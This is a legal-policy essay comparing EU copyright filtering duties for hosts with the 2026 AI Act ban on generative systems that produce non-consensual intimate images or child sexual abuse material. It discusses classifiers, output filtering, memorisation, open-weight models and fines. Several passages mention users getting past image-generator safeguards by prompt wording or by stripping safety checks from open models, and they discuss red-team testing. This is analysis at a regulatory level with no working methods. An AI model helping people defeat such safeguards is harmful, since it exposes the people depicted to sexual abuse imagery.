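# Proportionate filtering duties for hosts of user content as a model for duties on generative AI providers to prevent specific harmful outputs

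## Hosts, generative AI providers and the duty to filter

A filtering duty is a legal obligation on an online company to stop particular unlawful material from reaching people through its service. European law has placed such duties mainly on hosts, which store content uploaded by their users and give others access to it. In 2018 the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate legislation, drafted a copyright rule that would have made hosts take "effective and proportionate measures" against specific works that appeared without their owners' permission. A small host with few uploads would have had to do less than a large one, and the measures required would have changed as technology developed. The rule became Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which requires "best efforts".

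Generative AI providers are companies or people that offer a model, or a system built on one, that produces text, images, audio or video on request. These systems can produce unlawful material, such as copyrighted song lyrics or a sexual image of a real person made without their consent, and legislators have begun to make providers responsible for preventing it. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 to ban certain systems that generate sexual material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, the date given in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). Anyone who drafts or applies such a rule faces the problem the Council had with hosts. No filter catches everything, and filters also block some material they should allow, so the law has to settle how much effort is enough.

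### From upload to audience

A user of a video-sharing site might upload a home video with a hit record playing in the background. The host stores the file, gives it a page and perhaps recommends it to other users, who watch it. Nobody at the company chose the song, and probably nobody there has seen the video.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, the general law on online intermediaries, defines hosting as "storage of information provided by, and at the request of" a user. A host that also spreads the stored material to the public counts as an online platform. Article 17 of the copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), covers a narrower group of services. They must have as a main purpose giving the public access to large amounts of protected material from their users, and must organise and promote this material for profit. The article excludes non-profit encyclopedias,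 open-source software platforms, online marketplaces and cloud storage for a person's own files.

Before the video goes public, the host can compare it with reference files, which are copies or fingerprints of known items (a fingerprint is a compact numerical summary of a recording or picture). This is called upload matching, and it works only if somebody has supplied the reference file. After publication, the record company may find the video and send a notice, and the host can take the video down. If another user later uploads the same recording, the host can recognise it and refuse it.

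The uploader may have had a right to use the music, in which case the filter has made a wrongful block (the blocking of lawful content). Article 17 therefore gives users a complaint procedure and requires human review of decisions to remove their uploads or disable access to them. But the video already exists throughout this process, and the host decides only whether to allow it, not what it contains.

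### From prompt to picture

A generated image starts with a prompt, the user's typed description of what the picture should show. The app passes the prompt to a model and displays the image it produces. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator from April 2026, describes classifiers that check the request before the model receives it. The service refuses the request if it breaks the company's policy. A classifier is a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as sexual imagery. It needs no copy of the item, which is the main practical difference from a reference file. The company chooses the score at which it blocks an item.

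Requests that pass go through a second check. In the card for the later ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes a separate safety model that checks all text and images going into the generator and can stop the process there. It then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This last step is output filtering, which means checking what a model produces before the user receives it and blocking or changing what is prohibited. Some of these classifiers are very narrow. The index on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists a model card for one that covers only images of child sexual abuse.

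A provider can also act long before anyone types a prompt. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain that runs from creative works to digital data, training datasets, training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), deployment and the generated output. Developers also rate outputs and adjust the model in response, so the chain loops back. The article concerns US copyright law, but its central observation that companies and users make choices with legal consequences at each stage applies more widely.

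The recitals, or explanatory preamble, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list possible safeguards that include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening prompts, filtering content, restricting use and acting on reports of misuse. Output control means any measure that makes a prohibited output less likely, including output filtering.

Once the user has the picture, the provider can usually no longer control it. If the user posts it on a video or image site, it becomes an upload like the home video, and the host's duties begin.

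### Models, systems and what a model retains

One company may handle everything from training a model to displaying its outputs, or several may share the work. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed how researchers and regulators use the terms "model" and "system" and found the boundary between them unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act similarly treat a model as a system only once someone adds components such as a user interface.

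On that definition, training a model to refuse changes the model, while a filter that checks finished images is part of the system. This distinction can determine who is held responsible for an output. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components added at the system level had elicited the offending behaviour.

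The split is sharpest with an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter it outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stresses that developers cannot recall such a model once people have downloaded it, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and a filter on its own servers does nothing for a copy running on somebody else's computer. The developer can therefore influence that copy only through what it did before release, where the choice of training data seems to matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the data can be ten times more effective against later harmful retraining than defences added after training, though it may reduce some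 useful abilities.

A model is largely a set of numbers rather than a store of files, but it can also reproduce passages or images from its training data, a capacity called memorisation. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which concerns what the model's parameters encode, from extraction, which concerns what the model outputs. A model may have memorised a text that nobody manages to extract. Researchers normally accept a match as evidence of memorisation only if it runs to at least 50 tokens, the fragments in which language models process text, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can be stock phrases. A match also does not show memorisation if the user put the words in the prompt, because repeating them shows only that the model can follow an instruction.

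Some matches are far too long for such explanations. Cooper reproduces a passage from a *Harry Potter* novel that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B generated almost word for word, as part of an extraction of the entire book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports long extracts from four commercial models. For works like these, the distinction between a company that stores content and one that makes it is less clear than it first looks.

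### Removing, keeping down, preventing

Lawmakers can oblige a company to act against unlawful material at different times, and the burden varies a great deal with the timing.

Removal after notice is the oldest and lightest duty. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it learns of it. Anyone may send a notice, and the host's reporting form must let them explain why the material is illegal and give its exact location, such as a web address. The notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

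The United States has a stricter version for intimate images under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, began enforcing it against platforms in May 2026 (FTC, 2026). A platform must remove an image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request or face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act covers "digital forgeries", including those made with AI, but the removal duty falls on the platform where the image appears, regardless of who made the tool that produced it.

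A stay-down duty begins with the same notice and continues after removal. The host has to keep the item from reappearing, which in practice means comparing later uploads with the one it took down.

A duty to prevent applies before an item appears on the service. Article 17, in the directive's title on *Measures to achieve a well-functioning marketplace for copyright*, sets out three duties for hosts without a licence. They must make best efforts to keep specific works unavailable if the rightholders have supplied "the relevant and necessary information". They must also remove works after a sufficiently substantiated notice, and make best efforts to prevent future uploads of those works.

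The directive's treatment of young companies shows that legislators saw these duties as separate burdens. A host that has operated in the EU for less than three years and has a turnover below €10 million must seek licences and remove works after notice. If it draws more than 5 million unique visitors a month, it also has the stay-down duty. Only hosts outside this exception bear the full duty to prevent.

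Both the stay-down duty and the duty to prevent push a host towards inspecting every upload. EU law forbids states to impose general monitoring, meaning checks of everything users store or send for any illegality, and Article 17 repeats the prohibition. The usual way to reconcile these duties with the prohibition is to limit the search to items on a list, so that the host does not have to judge whether each upload is lawful.

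A duty to remove content after notice fits generative AI poorly, because a picture delivered to one user has no public address and the provider often has nothing to take down. A report may still reveal a weakness that the provider can repair, but the repair helps prevent future harmful outputs and does not remove the reported one. Legislators therefore mostly want providers to prevent harmful outputs, and prevention is the most demanding of the duties that hosts bear.

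### Three prohibited outputs

The lyrics of a named song are the closest AI counterpart to the works that Article 17 protects. The song's owner has the text, and a company can compare an output with it. Reproducing the lyrics is lawful with permission or under an exception to copyright. For uploads to hosts, the exceptions include quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. In a case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, a German court found that both the output and the memorised copy inside the model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when *Extracting books from production language models* appeared in January 2026.

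The ban introduced by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Material is realistic if the person's face, voice or body appears credible and lifelike, even in a fanciful setting. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies do not count. There may be no earlier picture to compare the output with, and inspecting the image cannot establish whether the person consented.

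The regulation takes its definitions of child sexual abuse material from the EU's 2011 directive on the sexual abuse of children, and its recitals include wholly or partly synthetic material. The prohibition applies whether or not the person shown consented. The only exception is where national law recognises a defence that the conduct was not "without right". Unlike with lyrics or an intimate image of an adult, a provider therefore does not have to check for a licence or permission, but it still has to recognise material that may not resemble any known file.

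### Storing and making

The language of Article 17 has already appeared in proposals for AI. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models would have committed signatories to make "best efforts" to avoid overfitting, which means fitting a model too closely to particular data. The aim was to make systems built on the model less likely to produce infringing copies.

In *From Upload to Output Filters*, De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profits, argued for deleting the measure because upload filters deal with material on its way to the public, whereas a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the person who requested it. If that person later publishes the answer, the existing rules for hosts apply. The argument has some force for song lyrics, where a private copy may do the owner little damage and the filter cannot detect what the user intends to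 do with the text. It is much weaker for sexual material, since the 2026 ban applies to systems that generate it whether or not anyone publishes the result.

Another difference supports stricter duties for AI companies. The law has been lenient with hosts largely because somebody else made the file and chose to upload it. A generative AI provider may have selected the training data, trained the model and built the system that composes the output, so it has more chances to prevent harm and less basis for claiming to be a bystander. But the user writes the prompt and may have worked hard to get around the safeguards. It is unclear whether legislators and courts can apply a duty written for companies that store other people's files to companies whose systems make the content.

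## The "effective and proportionate measures" standard for hosts

The phrase "effective and proportionate measures" comes from the Council's 2018 draft of the directive. Negotiators replaced it before the directive became law, so it does not appear in Article 17, but much of its substance remains in that article and in the recitals. Anyone who wants to apply the host standard to generative AI therefore has to know which version they are using.

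### From the Commission's proposal to the Council's draft

The European Commission proposed the copyright directive in September 2016. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a table from September 2018, sets out the Commission's text beside those of the Parliament and the Council. In the Commission's version, Article 13 (later Article 17) required hosts with large amounts of uploaded works to cooperate with rightholders on measures to make licence agreements work in practice, or to keep works that the rightholders had identified off the service. The measures had to be "appropriate and proportionate", and the Commission gave "effective content recognition technologies" as its example.

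The Commission gave little guidance on whether a particular host had done enough. It mentioned the nature of the service, the availability of technologies and their effectiveness "in light of technological developments" only as topics for hosts and rightholders to consider when they met to define best practices. It did not mention size, cost or the number of uploads. Article 13 also had no liability rule of its own. A host could keep the general exemption from liability for content it did not know about and still have to take measures, and the article did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

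By April 2018 the Council had rebuilt the article around liability. Bulgaria then held the presidency, so it chaired the Council's meetings and wrote the compromise texts. Its draft of 23 April, published as *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2018), treated the host itself as communicating its users' uploads to the public. An earlier version had limited this to hosts that acted "in full knowledge of the consequences of" their actions. Most national delegations found that test unclear or too restrictive, and the presidency removed it. A host would now need permission for every protected work its users made public, even if it did not know the work was there, and would lose the general hosting exemption where copyright was concerned.

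This was a harsh rule for companies that do not choose what their users upload, and many delegations wanted something to balance it. Article 13(4) of the Council's draft therefore let a host without a licence escape liability if it could demonstrate "best efforts" to prevent the availability of specific works "by implementing effective and proportionate measures".

Under draft Article 13(5), courts judging the measures were to consider, "among other factors", the nature and size of the service, including its audience, and the amount and type of works that users uploaded. They were also to consider whether measures were available, what they cost and how effective they were in light of technological developments and industry best practice.

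### The May mandate and the final negotiations

On 25 May 2018 the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's position for negotiations with the Parliament. They kept all of April's factors and added only that courts, in weighing the size of a service, were to consider in particular whether a microenterprise or a small enterprise ran it. Agence Europe's *Member states decide on their negotiating position for 'copyright' directive* noted at the time that the mandate did not include a lighter liability regime for these companies.

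The May mandate also required rightholders to provide "relevant and necessary information" about their works, whereas the April text had required only "information". The ambassadors amended April's recital on the exemption so that a host had to show that it had "acted in a diligent manner", an idea that became central to the final text. The mandate has no counterpart to April's recital 38e, a long passage on proportionality, though much of its substance returned in recital 66 of the directive.

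The Parliament took a different approach in September 2018. Its Article 13 required hosts to conclude licensing agreements and, where rightholders did not want to license, required both sides to cooperate in good faith to keep the works off the service. It had no exemption for a host that tried hard to do this and failed. The Parliament also wanted best practices that avoided automatically blocking content. A large host would therefore have been fully responsible for what its users uploaded, but discouraged from using the most obvious way to control it.

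The Council's approach largely prevailed. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a note of 17 January, the new Romanian presidency reported that it had moved the rules on liability relief and stay-down closer to the May mandate, with broad support from the delegations. The delegations still disagreed about smaller companies. Some wanted to exclude them from the article, while others wanted courts to consider size only when assessing whether a host's efforts were proportionate. France wanted the article to cover small and medium-sized firms, while Germany wanted them excluded, according to CREATe's *Franco-German agreement reached on Copyright Directive, new trilogue dates confirmed* (2019). The two governments had reached an agreement by early February, and the final directive included a lighter regime for certain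 new hosts in Article 17(6).

EDRi, a European digital rights network, published its *Unofficial consolidated version* in mid-February 2019. It already contains the final wording, which makes hosts liable for unauthorised works "unless the service providers demonstrate" that they have met the conditions.

### Which factors survived

Article 17(5), as enacted, lists fewer factors than the Council's version. The list is open-ended, and courts must apply it "in light of the principle of proportionality".

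| Subject | Council draft (2018) | Directive (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| The service | Nature, size and audience; the May mandate adds a reference to micro and small enterprises | Type, audience and size |
| The uploads | Amount and type of works | Type of works |
| The measures | Availability, cost and effectiveness | Availability of "suitable and effective means" and their cost |
| Technological change | Part of the factor on measures | Recital 66 only |
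| Industry practice | Part of the factor on measures | Part of the main duty in Article 17(4), and recital 66 |

The amount of uploaded material is the only factor dropped from the list that does not reappear in recital 66. It still helps determine whether the article covers a service, because recital 63 refers to the number of protected files that users have uploaded. Once a service is covered, a court may still consider volume under the words "among others", but the article does not require it to. Volume is an awkward guide to how much effort to require of a host, because more uploads expose rightholders to more copying but also give the host more files to check.

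Moving technological change to a recital probably matters less. Courts must still consider the availability of suitable means, which changes whenever better tools come onto the market. Recital 66 adds "the evolving state of the art as regards existing means, including potential future developments". A host can hardly use a tool that does not exist yet, so the sensible reading of the last phrase is that a filter which is adequate one year may be inadequate a few years later, and a host cannot rely indefinitely on the system it first installed.

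The draft's factors applied to the preventive measures, whereas the enacted factors apply to all the host's obligations under Article 17(4), including a new obligation to seek a licence. The draft also stated that a host without permission "shall prevent" the works from being available, although an exemption softened this requirement. The enacted article has no such requirement. A host must make best efforts if it wants to avoid liability, and the appearance of an unlicensed work does not by itself prove that the host failed to make them.

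Article 17 also does not specify a technology. The Commission's proposal gave content recognition as an example, but the Council's 2018 version of the article, then numbered Article 13, left it out. Poland still argued before the EU's Court of Justice that hosts could not comply with the enacted article without automatic filters that threaten lawful speech, but its challenge failed.

### How a host becomes liable and how it escapes

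Suppose a user uploads a video containing a commercial recording, and the host has no licence for it. Giving the public access to the video is an act that copyright law reserves to the rightholder, so the host is liable by default. The record company does not have to show that anyone at the host knew about the recording or encouraged the upload.

To avoid liability, the host must first have made best efforts to get permission. The May mandate said that hosts should obtain authorisation, but it did not make best efforts to do so a condition of the exemption. Rightholders can still refuse, so a host can make best efforts and still have no licence. But because the conditions are cumulative, a host that never approached the record company does not qualify for the exemption, even if its filter is excellent.

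The record company has to identify the recording and give the host the relevant and necessary information. For a service that uses upload matching, this would normally mean a reference file. The host must then make best efforts to keep the recording unavailable. If a copy still gets through, the host has a defence provided it can show that its efforts met the standard.

Once the record company sends a notice, the host has two further duties, which apply "in any event", however good its earlier efforts were. It must quickly remove the video or disable access to it, and it must make best efforts to prevent future uploads of the recording. The directive sets the same standard of diligence for the second duty, known as stay-down, as for the effort to prevent the first upload.

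A host that meets all these conditions is not liable for the unauthorised communication, though national courts may still issue injunctions against it (recital 66). Services whose main purpose is piracy cannot use the exemption (recital 62), which is meant for legitimate businesses where infringement is a side effect. The same distinction would be useful in a rule for AI, because some apps exist mainly to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

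### Who has to prove what

The host bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence about its efforts is inconclusive. The April draft changed "proves" in the Council's text to "demonstrates", and the directive kept the change, but the result is much the same.

The practical reason for this arrangement is that the host knows how its filter works, which settings it chose, what alternatives it rejected and how much it spent. A record company can see that a recording got through, but it can seldom tell whether the cause was a careless setting or a distortion that would have defeated any available tool. If rightholders had to prove lack of effort, a host could benefit from keeping poor records. The same imbalance exists between an AI provider and a person whose likeness appears in an image its system generated, and it may well be larger, since the provider also controls the training data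 and the model.

Rightholders can ask for some of this information without going to court. Article 17(8) entitles them to "adequate information on the functioning of" a host's practices, though not to a detailed account for each work, and recital 68 protects the host's business secrets. A recital in the Commission's proposal called for services to tell rightholders the success rate of their recognition technology. The May mandate gave the success rate as an example of what a host should disclose, but the final directive does not mention it. A rightholder may therefore learn what kind of system a host uses and how it operates without learning how often it works. This is a serious gap because the standard depends partly on effectiveness.

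### When the rightholder supplies nothing

The preventive duty depends on the rightholder's cooperation. Under recital 66, a host should not be liable for an unidentified work if it cannot act because the rightholder has supplied no information and sent no notice. The Council of the European Union's April draft had a similar rule. A host does not have to guess which uploads somebody might object to, and a search for anything unlawful would conflict with the ban on general monitoring.

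How much information rightholders must provide depends on the circumstances. Recital 66 mentions the size of the rightholder and the type of work, so a self-employed photographer presumably does not have to supply material in the same form as a large record company. The directive leaves the details to be worked out in practice.

If the record company does nothing in advance, the host is protected only until it receives a sufficiently substantiated notice. It must then remove the video, even if it never received a reference file. To keep the recording from returning, however, the host again needs information good enough to recognise it. A notice that gives only the address of one video may be enough for removal but not for stay-down, unless the host can make a usable fingerprint from the file it has just taken down.

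The position of a host that has never tried to obtain a licence is less clear. Article 17(4) makes trying to obtain one a separate condition, but recital 66's passage on unidentified works does not mention it. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, so a host would be unwise to rely on the rightholders' silence alone.

### The diligent operator

Article 17(4) measures a host's preventive efforts against "high industry standards of professional diligence". Under Recital 66, the test is whether the host took every step that a diligent operator would have taken to keep the works off its site, so good intentions are not enough. If well-run services of a similar kind and size use a much better filter that the host could afford, the host will struggle to defend a poor one by showing that it operated it conscientiously. The word "high" suggests that average practice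 may not be enough either.

The comparison also protects hosts, because a diligent operator does not spend a ruinous sum to catch a handful of copies. Recital 66 requires courts to consider cost, the size of the service and proportionality together with best industry practice. The steps a host takes should be effective for their purpose but should not go beyond what is necessary to achieve it. Neither the article nor the recital gives a detection rate that a host must reach, so courts have to decide case by case how much is required between these two limits.

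This makes the law flexible but somewhat circular, because courts are to look at what good companies in the industry do, while companies look to the law for what they should do. If a few large hosts have built expensive systems, their practice may become the standard for everyone else, subject to the allowance for size and cost. If the whole industry does little, the standard may stay low. The directive tries to address this by requiring the Commission to organise discussions among hosts, rightholders and users' organisations and then issue guidance. The Council of the European Union's May mandate would have gone further, asking member states to try to set up mechanisms for assessing whether hosts' measures were effective and proportionate, and to report on these to the Commission. Article 17 omits that request, so much depends on guidance and litigation. A diligence standard for AI providers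 would have the same weakness, though a regulator that could test systems itself would reduce it.

### Content that nobody can recognise in advance

In recital 38e of its April draft, the Council accepted that in some cases a host might be able to avoid unauthorised content only after rightholders had notified it. According to the presidency's covering note, this could happen because the available technology was not efficient enough or because rightholders had not provided data beforehand. Recital 66 of the directive keeps this point and links it to the type of content, since means that are appropriate and proportionate for one type may not be for another.

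For example, audience members might record a play on their phones and upload it. If the theatre has no official recording, ordinary upload matching has nothing to compare the video with. Software that could recognise the script from the actors' speech might be inaccurate or far too expensive for the host. Even a diligent host could not have stopped the first upload. The host can wait for the theatre's notice, then take the video down and try to block further copies.

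The concession follows from the idea of best efforts, because best efforts do not include measures a company has no way to take. It may also be temporary. If accurate and affordable speech recognition became available, the host would have "suitable and effective means" and would have to consider using them.

A generative AI provider usually has nothing to take down, so the same concession would leave it only a duty to prevent a repetition after somebody had reported the harm. Legislators could ask for more, since a provider can also change its training data or leave out the ability to edit photographs of real people. The standard would demand much more if "suitable and effective means" covered these decisions as well as filters.

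## Duties the law already places on generative AI providers

The EU's ban on AI systems that generate certain sexual material already covers decisions of this kind. An authority applying it to an image generator looks at the system's design, training and user functions as well as its filters. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices that the Act forbids outright. The ban is the closest thing in current EU law to an Article 17 for generative AI, although it regulates the supply of a product rather than the presence of copies on a service.

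### What the ban covers

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) concerns realistic intimate material, including video and audio, made without the person's consent, and point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. Both points prohibit placing a system they cover on the EU market, putting it into service or using it. Because the offence is supplying or using the system, an authority could probably act on its own test results before any victim comes forward.

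Consent must relate to the particular generation or manipulation, so someone who agreed to pose for a nude photograph has not agreed to a video that an AI system makes from it. Article 5(1b) exempts ordinary editing that does not expose more of the person's intimate parts or change the nature of the sexual activity. Recital 12 gives the examples of changing the background, adding a text heading and improving the contrast. This exemption applies only to point (ba), so it does not cover a tool that sharpens existing child sexual abuse material. Under the recital, clothing try-on apps and medical simulations also fall outside the ban if they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented.

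The rule for users is narrower than the rule for providers. A deployer, the AI Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, breaks the ban only by using the system to make the prohibited material. An illustrator who draws landscapes with a badly protected generator does not break the ban, nor does one who gets a prohibited picture by accident. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude therefore probably falls outside the Act, and any punishment would have to come from national criminal law.

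*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), written for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares several laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, which differ considerably. In England and Wales, it is a crime to make an intimate image of someone deliberately, or to request one, unless that person consented or the accused reasonably believed they had. In South Korea, creating a sexually explicit deepfake carries up to seven years in prison. Australian federal law punishes transmitting the material and treats having also created it as an aggravating factor. The AI Act adds a duty on the company that supplied the tool.

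### Tools made for the purpose

Article 5(1a) bars providers from supplying two groups of systems. One group is systems whose intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material. The AI Act determines intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company that advertises an app for undressing women in photographs therefore breaks the ban, even if a filter blocks some of the pictures.

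This resembles the copyright directive's treatment of piracy services, which cannot use the exemption for diligent hosts. British law also singles out nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on new offences that cover these tools, so the people behind an app may face prosecution as well as regulation in Britain.

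Recital 12 adds that if a system is intended to generate material of the kind in point (ba), its safeguards should include a way of distributing it that enables the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person shown. This presumably concerns apps for adults who want sexual images of themselves. Such an app can be lawful, but the company has to know that the person who consented is the person in the photograph. A tick box would hardly be reliable, and a proper identity check means collecting sensitive personal data, which the company must handle under EU data protection law.

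### Tools that people can misuse

Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, points out that the ban covers general image generators and chatbots as well as dedicated nudification apps. Its coverage of general systems matters more for the large AI companies. The case that drew the most public attention involved one of these systems, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

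A user might upload a colleague's portrait to an app that edits photographs from typed instructions and ask it to remove her clothes. The app's maker, which does not advertise nudity, breaks the ban only if the prohibited result is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", getting it takes no significant technical modification, and reasonable and adequate safeguards are missing.

Foreseeability will seldom be in doubt for an app that edits pictures of real people, since nudification apps have been notorious for years. Reproducibility is less clear. The word seems to exclude a single freak result, but the regulation does not specify a number of attempts or a success rate. If a request gets past the safeguards once in fifty attempts on average, and each attempt is independent, a user who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance of obtaining at least one picture (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). For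 the victim, that is reproducible enough, particularly if attempts are free, but a provider would reply that its system refused 98% of the requests.

The condition about technical modification separates ordinary users from people who rebuild the system. Clever prompt wording plainly does not count as a modification, while retraining a model on thousands of pornographic pictures probably does. Small add-on files are harder to classify because someone else has trained them and the user only has to download and load them, yet they change how the model behaves. If authorities judge by the user's effort, loading such a file is not a significant modification, and the original provider may have to guard against it. They may well reach the opposite result if they judge by the change to the model.

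A model is not unlawful just because it can generate images of naked bodies. Under Recital 12, the ban should not keep providers from developing the technical capability to generate images or video. A model can also produce a prohibited output without its provider having broken the law, provided the provider's safeguards were good enough.

### What counts as reasonable and adequate

The recital's examples of safeguards range from data cleaning to notice and action mechanisms and cover most of a system's life cycle. Some change the model itself, some operate during use, and others deal with the account holder or let outsiders report problems. The recital lists these as measures that safeguards "could include", so a provider does not need all of them and may use others.

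"Reasonable" means reasonable for the specific AI system. A provider that receives every prompt through its web service can take measures that the publisher of a downloadable program cannot. The recital does not mention the provider's size or the cost of the measures, though a court could consider cost when deciding what is reasonable.

"Adequate" is the stricter requirement. Measures are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. They must do so taking into account known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. A provider therefore has to test its system against such misuse as well as ordinary requests.

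The host standard is circular because it relies on existing industry practice. The AI rule partly avoids this by adding a test of results. If every image generator on the market had the same weak filter, that filter might count as state of the art, but it would still be inadequate if it let too much through. The rule is harder to apply when even the best available safeguards are inadequate. On a strict reading, a provider would then have to withdraw the risky function, such as editing photographs of real people. A more lenient authority might hold that nobody can reasonably do better than the state of the art. The strict reading fits the text better, because the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but it would put a popular product at risk.

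The article and its recital are also in some tension. The article's standard of reliable prevention sounds close to a guarantee, whereas the recital's standard of a sufficient reduction in likelihood accepts that some prohibited pictures will get through. Since the article prevails over the recital, a provider should not treat "sufficiently reduce" as permission for a small but steady number of failures. But no safeguard for a generative model works every time, and a rule that demanded perfection would leave the words "reasonable and adequate" without effect.

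The word "demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence. Article 17 expressly puts the burden of proof on hosts. Article 5 does not do so for providers, but a provider that has never measured how often its safeguards fail will find it hard to show that they are adequate. Testing safeguards against child sexual abuse material is legally delicate, because a tester who gets past them has produced the material. Under Recital 13, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce outputs it should not. However, this protection depends on a defence under national law, so a test that is lawful in one member state could be legally risky in another.

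### Correcting misuse, and open-weight models

A provider must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or somebody reports. This is the closest counterpart to a host's stay-down duty, but the AI provider looks for the weakness that let the picture through, such as a phrase its prompt filter missed, rather than for copies of a file. A reference file of the first picture would be of little use because the next picture made the same way might show a different person.

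Recital 12 sets a higher standard for providers that keep effective control over their system, for instance because people use it through a website. Their safeguards could include following up on misuse and giving people a way to report it, within the limits of privacy law. Other providers' corrective measures have to be reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source, so a developer that cannot recall copies of its model does not have to recall them.

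The allowance concerns correction after release, so it does not exempt open-weight developers from prevention before release, when they still choose the training data and decide whether to publish at all. The ban covers AI systems, so a developer who publishes only parameters might argue that it has supplied a model and falls outside the ban. That argument is weaker if the release includes an interface or a program that generates pictures straight away.

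Koever reports that the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch warned against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Koever, the new rules take account of this by making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as a new system. *Targeted and Ignored*, an October policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), by contrast recommended that the rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

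Who should be held responsible depends largely on how easily users can remove the safeguards. If a user can disable a safety checker by deleting one line of code, the original developer can hardly call this a significant technical modification, and the user may be an anonymous private individual whom no authority will find. It seems fair to hold the developer responsible in that case. Koever's division of responsibility is more convincing when removing the safeguards takes expertise and a lot of computing power.

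### Fines and enforcement

The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2 December 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the higher figure applies to most companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups.

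A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore faces a fine of at most €140,000. A company that has outgrown the medium-sized category and has a turnover of €60 million faces up to €35 million, more than half its annual turnover, because the higher limit applies and 7% would be only €4.2 million. The 7% limit exceeds €35 million only when turnover is above €500 million. Jarovsky notes that small mid-caps, the category just above medium-sized firms, get the lower maximum for breaches of the Act's rule on marking AI-generated content but not for breaches of this ban. A small provider still needs adequate safeguards, since the lower cap reduces only the maximum fine.

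National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under the European Union's regulation, the AI Office generally has exclusive competence over a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The Commission also has enforcement powers over systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, where assessment begins with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform. A national authority would normally handle a small nudification app built on somebody else's open-weight model.

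That division leaves the most obviously illegal products to the authorities that may be least prepared. Germany has given the task to its Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts, Koever reports. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that shortly before the ban began to apply, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The European Commission says individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

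Many of the worst providers will be hard to reach by any of these routes. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which placed links to AI generation tools next to the politician's biography or portrait. They judge that most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, which the threat of a large fine may not deter.

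On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission therefore also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps were available or spreading through their services and what they had done about it. The duties of hosts and other intermediaries thus help to enforce a duty on AI providers.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

On the same day, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the two prohibitions and invited comments until 8 January 2027. The draft explains how the bans apply and supplements the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Those earlier guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively.

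The ban applied from the first day of the consultation, so providers have to judge whether their safeguards are adequate before the Commission has settled its own view. For now, recital 12 carries more weight than the draft guidelines because the legislators adopted it together with the ban. The final guidelines could still make a large practical difference if they explained how many attempts an authority should make, which methods of circumvention it should try and what failure rate it would accept.

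### Copyright and the Code of Practice

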